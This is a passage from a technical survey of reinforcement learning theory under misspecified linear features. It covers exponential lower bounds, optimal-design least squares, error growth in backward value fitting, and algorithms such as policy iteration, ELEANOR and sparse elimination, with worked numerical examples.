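*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) keeps the search problem but removes the tree. The learner faces k actions with unknown rewards and knows that some Φθ lies within ε of all k rewards. It observes the exact reward of any action it queries and must find an action whose reward is within δ of the best. Because there are no transitions and no noise, any failure is due to misspecification alone.

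If ε is zero, the task is easy. The learner queries d actions with linearly independent features and solves for θ. With ε above zero, let one action have reward δ and all the others zero, and use random unit vectors as features again. The weights δ·φ(a), where a is the rewarding action, predict its reward exactly. They are within ε elsewhere if all the inner products are below ε/δ. The dimension count then allows about exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²)) actions, and a learner that tries them in any order needs to go through half of them on average. For every δ > ε, there are features for which the learner needs at least

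½ exp( (d−1)ε² / (8δ²) )

queries. With d = 1,000 and δ = 2ε, this is about 2 × 10¹³. The learner has features accurate to ε, asks for an action within 2ε of the best, and has to search through trillions of actions to get it.

The bound falls steeply as the allowed error δ grows. It is about 530,000 queries at δ = 3ε but only 74 at δ = 5ε, which is fewer than the number of features. The bound becomes small once δ/ε is of order √d (up to a logarithm), and above this threshold there is an algorithm that always works.

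### Where to sample

The algorithm is ordinary least squares on well-chosen actions. Let ρ be a probability distribution over the actions, which statisticians call a design, and let

G = Σ_a ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ

G is the matrix ΦᵀDΦ of the least-squares formula with ρ as the data distribution. For any action b, φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) measures how poorly the design covers the direction of φ(b), and it is large if few of the sampled actions share that direction. Let g(ρ) be its largest value over all actions.

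The average of φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) over ρ is always d, because it equals the trace of G⁻¹G. The largest value can't be below the average, so g(ρ) ≥ d for every design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design reaches g(ρ) = d. Such a design needs at most d(d+1)/2 different actions, and 4d log log d + 16 are enough if we accept g(ρ) ≤ 2d. For d = 100, these bounds are 5,050 and 626, however many actions there are.

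Now write the true rewards as Φθ + Δ, where every entry of Δ is between −ε and ε. The learner queries the actions in the design and computes the least-squares weights θ̂. The part Φθ is linear, so the fit reproduces it exactly, and only Δ can cause an error:

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ_a ρ(a) Δ_a φ(a)

For any action b, whether or not the learner has queried it,

|φ(b)·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σ_a ρ(a) |φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a)|
≤ ε √( Σ_a ρ(a) (φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a))² )
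= ε √( φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) ) ≤ ε√(2d)

The second line uses the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The third holds because the sum in the middle collapses to φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹φ(b). Adding the gap between Φθ and the truth gives a worst error of at most

ε(1 + √(2d))

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the estimate is within 0.15 of the reward for every action, so the action with the highest estimate has a reward within 0.30 of the best.

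In the earlier example, actions A and B have features 1 and 2, and both have a true value of 1. With d = 1, the optimal design puts all the data on B, which has the larger feature. The fit is θ = 1/2, which predicts 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The worst error is 0.5, within the guarantee of ε(1 + √1) = 2/3. With 90 per cent of the data on A, the worst error was 0.69, which exceeds that guarantee. With equal data it was 0.4, so the optimal design is not the best choice for these particular values. Its purpose is to limit the worst-case error when the learner does not know the pattern of approximation errors.

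For d = 1,000, the upper bound guarantees an action within about 91ε of the best using at most 7,746 queries. The lower bound exceeds that number of queries only when δ is below about 3.6ε. The threshold grows with d at the same rate in both results, up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants differ widely.

#### Easier features

Many sets of features allow much smaller errors than random vectors do. Lattimore and colleagues give a measure, λ, for a particular feature matrix Φ and a budget of q queries. For each choice of q actions, they consider how large Φv can be in absolute value on any action if it is at most 1 in absolute value on the chosen ones. The smallest such maximum over all choices is λ. No learner with q queries can guarantee an error of ε(1 + λ) or less, but some learner can guarantee any error above ε(1 + 2λ). If the features are indicators of d groups of actions, one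 query per group gives λ = 1, and the error bound no longer contains the factor √d. For A and B, a single query of B also gives λ = 1, but a single query of A gives 2, because the prediction for B is twice the prediction for A.

### Why ordinary regression pays nothing extra

Ordinary regression is subject to the same misfit, but its error does not multiply the misfit by √d. Suppose the learner draws n actions at random from some distribution and we judge it by its average squared error on new actions from the same distribution. Under reasonable conditions on the features, Lattimore and colleagues give this error as of order d/n + ε². The first term comes from estimating d weights and vanishes with more data, leaving ε², which does not depend on d.

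Projection never increases distances in the weighted norm, so if the misfit has root-mean-square size ε, the error of the least-squares fit has root-mean-square size at most ε. The error at a single action can still be √d times as large, but only at actions that make up a small share of the data, so they barely affect the average. In the search with d = 1,000 and δ = 2ε, a learner that predicts zero for every action has a root-mean-square error of about δ divided by six million. That is a very good fit by the standard of regression, even though the learner has learned nothing about where the reward is.

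Even rare errors matter when a learner has to find the best action, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which favors overestimated actions.

### Backwards through the Bellman operator

So far the learner has observed true rewards. In a problem with H steps, it has to estimate Q* without observing the optimal value of the next state. The natural method is backward fitting. At each step h, starting from the last, the learner samples the state-action pairs in an optimal design for that step, adds the largest estimated Q-value at the next state to each reward, and fits the sums by least squares.

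Assume only that Q* is within ε of linear at each step, and let δ_h be the worst error of the estimate at step h. The targets for step h are off by up to δ_{h+1}, in addition to the misfit ε. The proof above goes through with ε + δ_{h+1} in place of ε under the square root, so

δ_h ≤ ε + √(2d)·(ε + δ_{h+1})

Each step multiplies the old error by √(2d), so the error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the classic analysis of value iteration, each update adds at most ε, so the bound grows only linearly. At d = 100, the bound is 15ε at the last step, 229ε one step earlier and about 650,000ε after five steps. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 after five steps would require features accurate to about 0.00000015.

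This is only an upper bound, so the actual error could be much smaller. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2019) studied the recursion in *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* and built small problems to see whether the growth occurs. In one problem, an agent first chooses between a reward of 10 and a chain of states. Each state in the chain has 100 actions, with features evenly spaced around the unit circle. Every action leads to the next state, and the rewards in the chain are noise with mean zero. Q* is therefore zero throughout the chain, the weights θ = 0 represent it exactly, and the right first choice is the reward of 10.

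The learner samples the two actions along the coordinate axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the most informative about the others. Suppose noise makes the next state appear to be worth m > 0. Both samples then have a target of about m, the fitted weights are about (m, m), and the action pointing diagonally between the axes gets an estimate of about √2·m. The learner takes this maximum as the value of the state and passes it back to the previous step. The error grows by a factor of √2 per step, or about a thousandfold in 20 steps, so an initial error of 0.01 is enough to make the chain look better than the reward of 10. In the experiments, the least-squares estimates diverged so badly that the learner could not identify the right first action.

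The factor here is √d with d = 2, and the same arithmetic works in any dimension. Let the actions be all points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and let the learner sample the d coordinate axes equally, which is an exactly optimal design. A target of m on every axis then gives an estimate of √d·m on the diagonal. For misspecification rather than noise to start the growth, let the only nonzero rewards be ε for the actions on the axes at the last step. Q* then lies between 0 and ε everywhere, so the zero function fits it to within ε.

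| Steps from the end (d = 100) | Bound with √(2d) | Bound for an exactly optimal design, with √d | Worst error in the sphere example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15ε | 11ε | 10ε |
| 2 | 229ε | 121ε | 101ε |
| 3 | 3,258ε | 1,221ε | 1,001ε |
| 4 | 46,086ε | 12,221ε | 10,001ε |
| 5 | about 652,000ε | 122,221ε | 100,001ε |

So backward least squares can come close to the bound, even with unlimited samples at the best possible design.

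#### Ways to limit the growth

Zanette and colleagues propose a different fit. Their learner estimates values at a set of anchor pairs. For any other pair, it writes the features as a weighted sum of the anchors' features, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values. It then predicts the pair's value by applying the same weights to the anchors' values. If C is the largest of these smallest sums over all pairs, each backward step multiplies the old error by at most C, and the loss of the final policy is at most of order H²C^H·ε plus sampling error.

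With the two axes as anchors, C is √2. With six evenly spaced directions over half the circle, it is about 1.035. Half the circle is enough because the learner can flip the sign of an anchor's value to get the value in the opposite direction. Over 50 steps, 1.035 compounds to about 5.6, and √2 to more than 30 million. If the anchors surround all the other features, as in the averagers of the 1990s, every prediction is a weighted average, so C is at most 1 and errors add up instead of multiplying.

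Using more anchors also leaves fewer samples for each one. In the chain of bandits, a target of C = 1.5 gave better estimates than 1.05 near the end of the chain, where the learner starts, but much worse estimates further back. In high dimensions, the number of anchors needed to keep C near 1 may be exponential in d, so controlling the error this way may take a very large number of samples.

A small inherent Bellman error also turns the multiplication into addition, as Zanette and colleagues showed in 2020.

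A large gap between the best action and the others helps in another way. Suppose d = 100 and ε = 0.01, so that a fit to true values has an error of at most 0.15, and the best action in each state beats every other by more than 0.30. At the last step, the greedy action is then optimal. One step earlier, the learner can simulate continuing greedily instead of using its estimates as targets, and the expected return is exactly Q*. The error is again at most 0.15, and the same holds at every earlier step. Du and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simulator and an exactly linear Q*.

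#### Could a cleverer method avoid it?

The sphere example shows only that one algorithm fails. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that if all we know is that Q* is exactly linear (ε = 0), any learner with a simulator needs at least about min(e^(cd), 2^H) queries in the worst case, for some constant c. The construction also uses nearly perpendicular features, here for exponentially many actions in each state. The best action's advantage is exponentially small at the last step, which is the only step with random rewards, and grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start. The learner therefore can't detect the advantage through the noise near the end, and has to search through the actions to find the best one near the start.

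They also prove that backward least squares succeeds when Q* is exactly linear, using on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries. Sampling error grows by a factor of about √d at each step of the recursion, or d^(H/2) in total, so the learner needs d^H times as many samples at each of roughly d design points to compensate. This is feasible for a horizon of two or three steps.

### Policy iteration with simulated returns

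The multiplication occurs because the learner fits its own previous estimates. Lattimore and colleagues avoid this with policy iteration, under the stronger assumption that Q^π is within ε of linear for every policy π. The learner first computes an optimal design over all state-action pairs. It then repeats three steps:

1. From each pair in the design, simulate the current policy many times for a fixed number of steps and average the discounted returns.
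2. Fit these averages by least squares, which gives an estimate of Q^π at every pair.
3. Switch to the policy that is greedy for the estimate.

The targets in the second step are returns that the policy earned in simulation. An error in the previous round may have led to a poor policy, but it does not enter the targets, and the Q-function of a poor policy is as close to linear as any other policy's. Each round's error is therefore at most ε(1 + √(2d)) plus sampling error, regardless of the error in the previous round. In the sphere example, all true returns are between 0 and ε, so the fitted values never exceed √d·ε. The error stays at or below 11ε however long the chain is, with the same features and design as before and only the targets changed.

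What remains is the classic error propagation of policy iteration, which Lattimore and colleagues track with a pointwise inequality from Munos's line of work. A worst evaluation error of δ leads to a loss of at most 2δ/(1−γ)² in the limit. Substituting the error of the fit gives a loss of order

ε√d / (1−γ)²

For d = 100 and γ = 0.9, the two formulas together give about 3,000ε. The bound for backward fitting over ten steps, roughly the same effective horizon, is about 370 billion ε.

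The number of simulated transitions is of order d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states. The amount of computation does depend on it, which Lattimore and colleagues call disheartening, because finding the design requires a pass over the features of all state-action pairs.

#### One factor of the horizon fewer

The factor 1/(1−γ)² can be improved, although they also believed it could not. Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) improve it in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* by changing the third step so that the policy switches to a new action only where the improvement is certain. If every estimate is accurate to within ω, the learner switches to the greedy action in a state only if the estimate for that action, minus ω, is above the estimate for the current action, plus ω.

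With this rule the policy never gets worse, since every switch is a true improvement. Where the learner does not switch, the current action is within 4ω of the best under the current Q-function, because the two estimates differ by at most 2ω and each is off by at most ω. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the optimal value by γ and adds at most 4ω, so in the limit the loss is at most 4ω/(1−γ).

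For d = 100 without sampling error, ω = 15.1ε, and the upper bound on the loss at γ = 0.99 is about 6,000ε, compared with 300,000ε for the ordinary greedy step. Scherrer and Lesner had removed the same factor by cycling through old policies, but the assumption here covers only policies that stay the same from step to step. The features may fit the Q-functions of cycling policies much worse.

The complete algorithm loses at most order ε√d/(1−γ), up to logarithms. It also needs no list of all states, because it builds its design from the states it has already met in simulation. Weisz and colleagues prove a matching lower bound: a learner that guarantees a loss of at most α needs at least

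exp( c·dε² / (α²(1−γ)²) )

queries in the worst case, for some constant c. If α is well below ε√d/(1−γ), the exponent is large. This has the form of the one-step bound, with the tolerance α scaled by the horizon.

### Two readings of the same threshold

Du and colleagues concluded that a good representation is not sufficient by itself, and that its approximation error ε must fall below a hard threshold that was absent from older approximation theory. They expected this to matter in practice because features often come from the last layer of a neural network, where d may be in the thousands or millions, which makes the threshold √(H/d) very small. They also stressed that the hard features are not unusual, since almost any random choice of unit vectors works in the tree.

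Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, drew the opposite lesson from the random vectors. If features chosen without any knowledge of the problem can fit every possible position of the reward to within ε, then a fit that good is no evidence that the features are useful. They also proved a positive result for the one-step problem without using optimal design. Their learner keeps the set of all weights consistent with its observations and always queries the action whose predicted reward varies most across these weights. After at most 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)) queries, the variation is small for every action. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner takes 1,384 queries to find an action within 0.76 of the best, a weaker guarantee than the 0.30 from optimal design.

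The positive results and the lower bound both depend on ε√d. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1/4, Van Roy and Dong's learner succeeds whenever ε√d is at most 0.01, and the optimal design raises this limit to nearly 0.09 when d is large. The exponential lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues becomes ½exp(2ε²(d−1)), which is about 33 million queries at ε√d = 3. Neither result covers the range in between.

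The theorems therefore do not conflict, and the disagreement is about what counts as a good representation. Van Roy and Dong's use of the term seems more helpful for choosing features. A best fit within 0.1 on a million actions means little if it takes 11,100 features, because random vectors achieve that. The same fit with ten features would be strong evidence that they capture something about the rewards. But Du and colleagues are right that a small ε alone, which is what the classic bounds require, cannot distinguish these cases.

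Additional features make the search easier only if they reduce the error ε faster than 1/√d, so that ε√d falls. Random vectors don't meet this condition. They fit k actions to within ε = √(8 ln(k)/d), which shrinks as d grows, but ε√d stays at √(8 ln k), or 10.5 for a million actions.

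## Learning by interaction with nearly linear problems, 2019 to 2026

A learner with a simulator can sample wherever the features require, but most agents begin each episode in a starting state and can collect data about another state only by reaching it. The fitting error from the previous section remains, and if each backward step multiplied it by about √d, the loss would still grow exponentially with the horizon. Theorists have therefore looked for assumptions, stronger than a good fit to Q*, under which the errors of successive steps add instead of multiplying.

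### Why errors add when Bellman updates stay near the class

Suppose the inherent Bellman error ε_BE is small. At step h, a learner working backward fits a linear function to the Bellman update of its own estimate Q̂_{h+1}. This estimate may be far from Q*, but it is linear, so its update is within ε_BE of some linear function. If the learner samples from a near-optimal design, the least-squares argument of the previous section applies with ε_BE as the only approximation error, and the fit is within (1 + √(2d))ε_BE of the update.

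The update itself is within δ_{h+1} of Q* at step h, because taking a maximum and averaging over next states cannot enlarge an error. Hence

δ_h ≤ δ_{h+1} + (1 + √(2d))·ε_BE

and after H steps the error is at most H(1 + √(2d))ε_BE, which is of order H√d·ε_BE. For d = 100 and five steps this is 76ε_BE, compared with the previous section's 652,000ε when we know only that Q* is within ε of linear.

The two formulas contain different errors, and ε_BE can be far larger than ε. This happens in the previous section's sphere example, which the new assumption rules out. The actions there are all the points on a unit sphere, so the largest prediction in a state equals the length of θ, and the Bellman update of a linear function is the same for every action. The sphere contains the opposite of each action, and a linear function gives opposite actions opposite values, so the closest linear function to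 a nonzero constant is the zero function. If predictions may be as large as 1, ε_BE is about 1, even though the zero function fits Q* to within ε.

### Data from the agent's own episodes

An agent that learns by interaction has to fit whatever pairs it happened to visit. Let Σ be the sum of φφᵀ over the k pairs it has visited at some step. The argument for optimal designs then bounds the misfit's effect on the prediction for a pair with features φ by

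ε_BE · √k · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

This can be large. Suppose the agent has made 99 visits to a state-action pair whose single feature is 0.1, and every target was too high by ε_BE. The fitted weight is then too high by 10ε_BE, and so is the prediction for an action with feature 1, which matches the formula. If the agent takes this action because of the inflated prediction, and the targets there are exact, the error falls to about 5ε_BE after one visit and below ε_BE after ten.

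Zanette and colleagues show that this correction works in general. The error can be large only in a direction of feature space where the agent has little data, and each visit adds data in that direction. Averaged over many episodes, the factor multiplying ε_BE is about √d, the same as for an optimal design, although the agent never computes one.

An error that makes an action look bad doesn't correct itself, because the agent avoids the action. The usual remedy is optimism, or acting on the highest value consistent with the data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) to each fitted value and cap the result at H. They assume that some linear model matches the rewards and the transition probabilities to within ζ. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial and does not depend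 on the number of states.

The bonus and the cap make the estimate nonlinear. This is harmless if the transitions are linear, since the Bellman update of any function is then linear. A small ε_BE, however, does not ensure that updates of nonlinear functions are close to linear, so a bonus could bring back exponential growth. Zanette and colleagues therefore keep every estimate linear. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, chooses the weights for all H steps together. The weights at each step must lie in a confidence region around the least-squares fit to the next step's estimate, and ELEANOR picks the allowed weights that give the highest predicted value at the starting state.

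ELEANOR's value estimate is optimistic only at the initial state, because changing the weights to raise the prediction in one state may lower it in another. Optimism at the initial state is enough for the regret bound. In 2020, Zanette and colleagues left open how to solve ELEANOR's optimisation problem efficiently.

*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) later improved the bound for nearly linear transitions. The table gives the part of each bound that does not shrink with more episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column takes d = 100, H = 10 and ζ = 0.0001, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the maximum return is 10. With this ζ, ε_BE is at most 0.0011.

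| Result | What is nearly linear | Loss per episode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | transitions and rewards | dH²ζ | 1 |
| Zanette and colleagues | Bellman updates of the class | √d·H·ε_BE | 0.11 |
| Vial and colleagues | transitions and rewards | √d·H²ζ | 0.1 |

The powers of H match because ε_BE already contains one factor of H. The extra √d in the first row comes from the analysis, which uses a larger bonus term for the misfit than necessary.

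Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They place a hard one-step search problem, of the kind in the previous section, at each step of the episode. Any algorithm then loses on the order of H√d·ε_BE per episode in at least one of the resulting problems.

Jin and colleagues point out that their proof uses the assumption of linear transitions only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce. But they also show that the assumption is hard to avoid if we want T^π to map the linear class into itself for every policy π. If there are finitely many states, each with two actions that have different features, this closure holds only if the transitions are linear.

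#### When the agent does not know the misfit

The algorithms of Jin and colleagues and of Zanette and colleagues both require the size of the misfit, ε, as an input, because it determines how much optimism they should use. Vial and colleagues remove this requirement. To illustrate with a one-step problem, suppose an agent takes the most uncertain action while its uncertainty is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The best threshold is about ε, since further exploration cannot remove the misfit. A threshold ten times too high leaves a loss ten times larger than necessary. The number of exploratory choices grows as one over the threshold squared, so a threshold ten times too low causes a hundred times as much exploration.

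Vial and colleagues use the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in turn. At each threshold, the agent discards only actions that are clearly worse than the best, by about the size of the threshold, and keeps the rest for the next threshold. A threshold far below ε still causes needless exploration, but only among actions that survived the earlier thresholds, so each needless choice loses little reward. Their algorithm for problems with many steps combines this scheme with backward fitting.

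Jin and colleagues' bound on the loss per episode contains a factor √(log K), so it grows with the number of episodes K and eventually becomes uninformative. If the user sets a tolerance in advance, the corresponding bound of Vial and colleagues does not grow with K, and their algorithm's memory and computation per episode stay bounded.

### Errors averaged over visited states

All three bounds use the largest misfit over all state-action pairs. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) instead uses the average misfit over the states that a policy visits. Suppose the transitions in one state are far from linear, but no policy reaches that state more than once in a thousand episodes. The largest misfit may then be about 1, which makes the three bounds vacuous, while the average misfit is about 0.001. If ζ is the average misfit, the regret over K episodes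 is at most a polynomial in d and H times (√K + ζK). The result covers general function classes, where d measures the complexity of the class. The paper also gives a version that does not require knowing ζ.

The analysis needs no concentrability coefficient because the agent gathers new data with each policy it tries, and the errors that affect an episode are those under that same policy's distribution.

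Optimism is harder to prove in this setting because an unbounded misfit in a rare state can push the estimate there below the true value. Li and Yang show that the estimate is still nearly optimistic on average over the states that the optimal policy visits. Their analysis uses a hypothetical extra process that collects data with that policy, so the guarantee requires a small misfit on those states, which the agent may not have seen.

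Methods that estimate a policy's value from its own simulated returns already tolerated average misfit, but the best of them needed on the order of 1/α³ samples to reach a loss of α. Li and Yang's bound reduces this to the order of 1/α². For α = 0.01, ignoring the factors in d and H, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million.

### Problems that need no exploration

In some problems the agent can learn about actions it never takes. For example, a warehouse manager might know all prices and costs, and how stock changes with orders and sales. Only future demand is uncertain, and the manager's orders do not affect it. After observing a month of demand, the manager can calculate what any ordering policy would have earned that month.

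*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* proves that a purely greedy learner succeeds in such problems. It estimates the demand process from past episodes, computes Bellman updates at a fixed list of "anchor" states and fits them by least squares. The misspecification term in its regret is (H/√λ₀)·ε_BE·K, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of φφᵀ over the anchors. (Listing every anchor twice would double λ₀ without adding any information, so the formula is meaningful only for a fixed list.)

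The paper's example is a storage problem, in which the agent buys and sells as prices change. The features interpolate linearly between evenly spaced storage levels, which are the anchors, so λ₀ = 1 and the loss per episode is of order H·ε_BE, without the factor √d. Like the averagers of the 1990s, interpolation takes a weighted average of neighbouring values, so it cannot enlarge an error. In simulations with three horizons, the greedy learner had lower regret than an optimistic version of the same method.

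The result does not extend to an agent that must learn either how its actions affect the state or the reward function. In either case, for every purely greedy algorithm there is a problem, even a small tabular one, in which its regret grows in proportion to K.

### Exactly linear Q* and exponentially many episodes

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that an agent cannot always learn efficiently if it knows only that Q* is linear, but their lower bound relies on an exponentially small advantage for the best action at the last step. A clear advantage makes the problem easy if the agent has a simulator. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that an agent without a simulator can still need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if the best action in every state beats all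 others by at least 1/24.

Their problem has a very large number of actions. Each action b has its own state and its own unit vector v(b), and the inner product of any two of these vectors is between −1/6 and 1/6. The dimension count from the previous section allows about exp(d/288) such vectors, or roughly 10¹⁵ for d = 10,000. One secret action, a*, is the best choice in every state. The agent starts in a random state, and in the state of action a its options are as follows:

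- Taking another action b moves the agent to b's state with probability p = v(a)·v(b) + 1/3 and otherwise ends the episode. The reward is −p/3.
- Taking a* gives a reward of v(a)·v(a*) + 1/3 and ends the episode.
- Taking a again gives a reward of 1/8 and ends the episode.

The optimal value of b's state is v(b)·v(a*) + 1/3, from taking a* there. The value of moving to b is therefore

−p/3 + p·(v(b)·v(a*) + 1/3) = p·v(b)·v(a*)

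The penalty cancels the 1/3, leaving a linear function of the features p·v(b) with weights v(a*). One more feature represents actions repeated in their own states. Q* is exactly linear, and the features contain no information about a*.

Before the last step, the agent observes the same rewards and transitions whichever action is a*, unless it takes that action. The rewards at the last step are linear with weights v(a*), so they would reveal a*. But p is at most 1/2, so an episode of 20 steps reaches the last step with probability at most one in 524,288. The agent can therefore identify a* only by chance, either by taking it or by reaching the last step. With a simulator, the agent can query the last step directly, where d + 1 queries with linearly independent features determine all the weights.

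The earlier guarantees do not apply because the Bellman updates of other linear functions are far from linear. For example, the update of the zero function is the reward, which singles out a* from exponentially many actions. Linear functions with d + 1 weights cannot do this for every possible a*.

Wang and colleagues also describe conditions that restore efficient learning when the best action has a clear advantage. One condition limits rare, large features by requiring that, for every policy and every weighted sum of the features, the ratio of the average fourth power to the square of the average square is at most a constant. Gaussian features satisfy this, but the hard problem does not, because its late steps are reached with exponentially small probability, and a feature that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a ratio of 1/q. When transitions are deterministic, an earlier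 algorithm by Wen and Van Roy learns efficiently assuming only that Q* is linear.

### When every policy has a linear Q-function

The policy iteration in the previous section assumed that every policy's Q-function is within ε of linear, and it needed a simulator. In 2019, Du, Kakade and colleagues asked whether an agent could do without the simulator. Weisz, György and Szepesvári proved that it could in *Online RL in Linearly 𝑞𝜋-Realizable MDPs* (2023).

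This assumption does not make the Bellman updates nearly linear, as the earlier chain without rewards showed. In one of their examples, one starting action pays 1 and leads to a room where nothing pays, and the other pays 0.5 and leads to a room where every action pays 0.5. Both are worth 1 in total. A single feature, equal to each state-action pair's total future reward, represents the Q-function of every policy exactly. But the two starting actions have the same feature and different immediate rewards, so every linear function misses the Bellman update of the zero function by at least 0.25 at one of them.

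The example fails to be linear only because of the rooms, where the agent's choice has no effect. If we skip the rooms and add their rewards to the preceding step, both starting actions give a reward of 1 and lead to the end, and the shortened problem is linear. Weisz, György and Szepesvári prove that this holds in general. They define the range of a state as the largest difference in value, over all policies, that the choice of action there can make. If no state has a small range, then the rewards and transitions are nearly linear.

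To see why, suppose that in every state s at step h, two actions "up" and "down" differ in value by g(s), which is at least 0.1. Let f be any function of these states with values between 0 and 1. Policy A takes "up" with probability 0.1·f(s)/g(s) and otherwise "down". Policy B always takes "down", and the two policies agree at all other steps. Then, at every pair one step earlier, the Q-functions of A and B differ by exactly 0.1 times the expected value of f at the next state. Each Q-function is within ε of linear, so their difference is within 2ε, and the expected value of f is within 20ε of linear. Since f was arbitrary, the transitions are nearly linear. (The proof for the general case, where the best pair of actions varies from state to state, loses further factors of d.)

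The argument fails in states where g is close to zero, but there the agent can take any action and lose little value. If the agent knew which states these were, it could skip them and run an algorithm for linear transitions, but it has to learn this too. The algorithm guesses the ranges, plans optimistically with a modified ELEANOR, and then compares its predictions with what it observes. A clear mismatch shrinks the region that can contain the policies' weights, and this can happen only about d times per step, up to logarithmic factors.

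The algorithm needs on the order of H¹¹d⁷/α² interactions to reach a loss of α. For d = H = 10 and α = 0.1 this is 10²⁰, so the result matters more for showing what is possible than for practical use. The theorem also requires the misspecification ε to be below the order of α²/(d⁶H⁸), or 10⁻¹⁶ in the example, whereas policy iteration with a simulator can tolerate an ε of about α/(H√d), or 0.003.

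As of 2023, Weisz, György and Szepesvári knew no efficient way to compute the algorithm's plans. They considered replacing ELEANOR with the bonus method of Jin and colleagues, which is easy to compute. But the only approximations they could find for the guess about the ranges had errors that multiply at each step, which would again make the total error exponential in H.

### When only a few features matter

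Another way to avoid the exponential bounds is to assume that Q* depends on few features. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, assume that at each step some unit-length weight vector with at most k nonzero entries fits Q* to within ε. For a small, fixed k, a grid of candidate vectors is enough, and its size is polynomial in the number of features d. With d = 100, k = 2 and a grid accuracy of 0.1, there are at most about 8.3 million candidates per step.

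In a one-step problem, a learner can find a good action by testing these candidates. Extending this method backwards over many steps would require accurate estimates for all actions, since the previous step uses the maximum and any action might attain it. Du, Yang and Wang prove that, even with one feature, an algorithm needs at least 0.9n samples to estimate the rewards of all n actions to within less than 2ε with probability at least 0.95.

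A small example shows where the 2ε comes from. Let every action have the feature value ε, and let the weight be either +1 or −1. The rewards then lie between 0 and 2ε if the weight is +1, and between −2ε and 0 if it is −1. If every action tried so far has given a reward of 0, both weights remain possible, and an untried action could give 2ε or −2ε. Any estimate of its reward is wrong by at least 2ε in one of these cases, so the learner has to try almost every action to guarantee a smaller error.

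Backward estimation can therefore double the error at each step. If the targets are already off by δ_{h+1}, the error bound becomes 2(ε + δ_{h+1}), which grows to 2,046ε after ten steps. Sparsity removes the √d from the recursion, but the repeated doubling still makes the bound exponential in H.

Du, Yang and Wang avoid the problem by never estimating all actions. Their algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate weights for each step and repeats the following procedure:

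1. At the first step, choose the candidate with the highest predicted value at the start. At each later step, choose the one with the highest average predicted value over the states that the earlier choices reach.
2. Run the resulting greedy policy and measure the average Bellman error at each step, which is the prediction minus the sum of the reward and the next step's predicted value.
3. Stop if every average is at most about 2ε. Otherwise, remove the candidates whose error was too large.

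At each step, the good candidate, which is within ε of Q*, is never eliminated. Its prediction is at most ε above Q*. The candidate chosen for the next step has the highest average prediction on a list that includes that step's good candidate, so this average is at most ε below the optimal value. The good candidate's Bellman error is therefore at most 2ε on average, whatever the states.

When the algorithm stops, its predicted value at the start is at least the optimal value minus ε. The gap between this prediction and the policy's actual return equals the sum of the average Bellman errors over the H steps, so the loss is at most 2Hε, plus sampling and grid errors. OLIVE, a standard elimination algorithm, also uses average Bellman errors, but its guarantee for these problems can be as weak as H√d·ε even with k = 1.

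An efficient learner cannot reduce its loss below order Hε, up to a logarithmic factor. Du, Yang and Wang divide a binary tree of H levels into blocks of b levels. In each block, only one sequence of b choices earns a reward, of size ε. A single feature, the same for all sequences, fits Q* to within ε, so the learner starts with a good approximation that contains no information about which choices to make. It has to find the rewarded sequences by trial and error. They prove that a loss below Hε/(2b) requires at least 0.1·b·2^b samples. With H = 100, the minimum is about two million samples for a loss below 2.5ε (b = 20) and about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ for a loss below ε (b = 50).

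### Errors that shrink near the best action

The bounds so far put the same limit on the misfit for good and bad actions. In 2016 Gopalan and colleagues showed that a standard optimistic algorithm can succeed without modification in one-step problems where the misfit is smaller than roughly the gap between the best action and the others. A more flexible condition lets the misfit grow with how bad an action is. It requires some linear function to fit the reward of each action a to within ρΔ(a), where Δ(a) is the difference between the best reward and the reward of a, and ρ is a fixed number below 1.

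The linear function is then exact at the best action, and its prediction for any other action a is below the best reward by at least (1−ρ)Δ(a). It therefore ranks the best action first, however large the misfit is elsewhere.

Finding this function can still be hard. The previous section's search problem with random unit vectors satisfies the condition if no inner product exceeds ρ in absolute value. For d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, there can be about 4 × 10¹³ actions for the learner to search through.

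The picture changes when ρ is small compared with 1/√d. Let D be the largest Δ among the actions still under consideration. The learner samples a near-optimal design over these actions until the noise is negligible, so the fit is within ω = √(2d)·ρD of the linear function. It then discards every action whose estimate is more than 2ω below the highest. The best action survives, and every other survivor has

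Δ(a) ≤ 4ω/(1−ρ) = (4√(2d)·ρ/(1−ρ))·D

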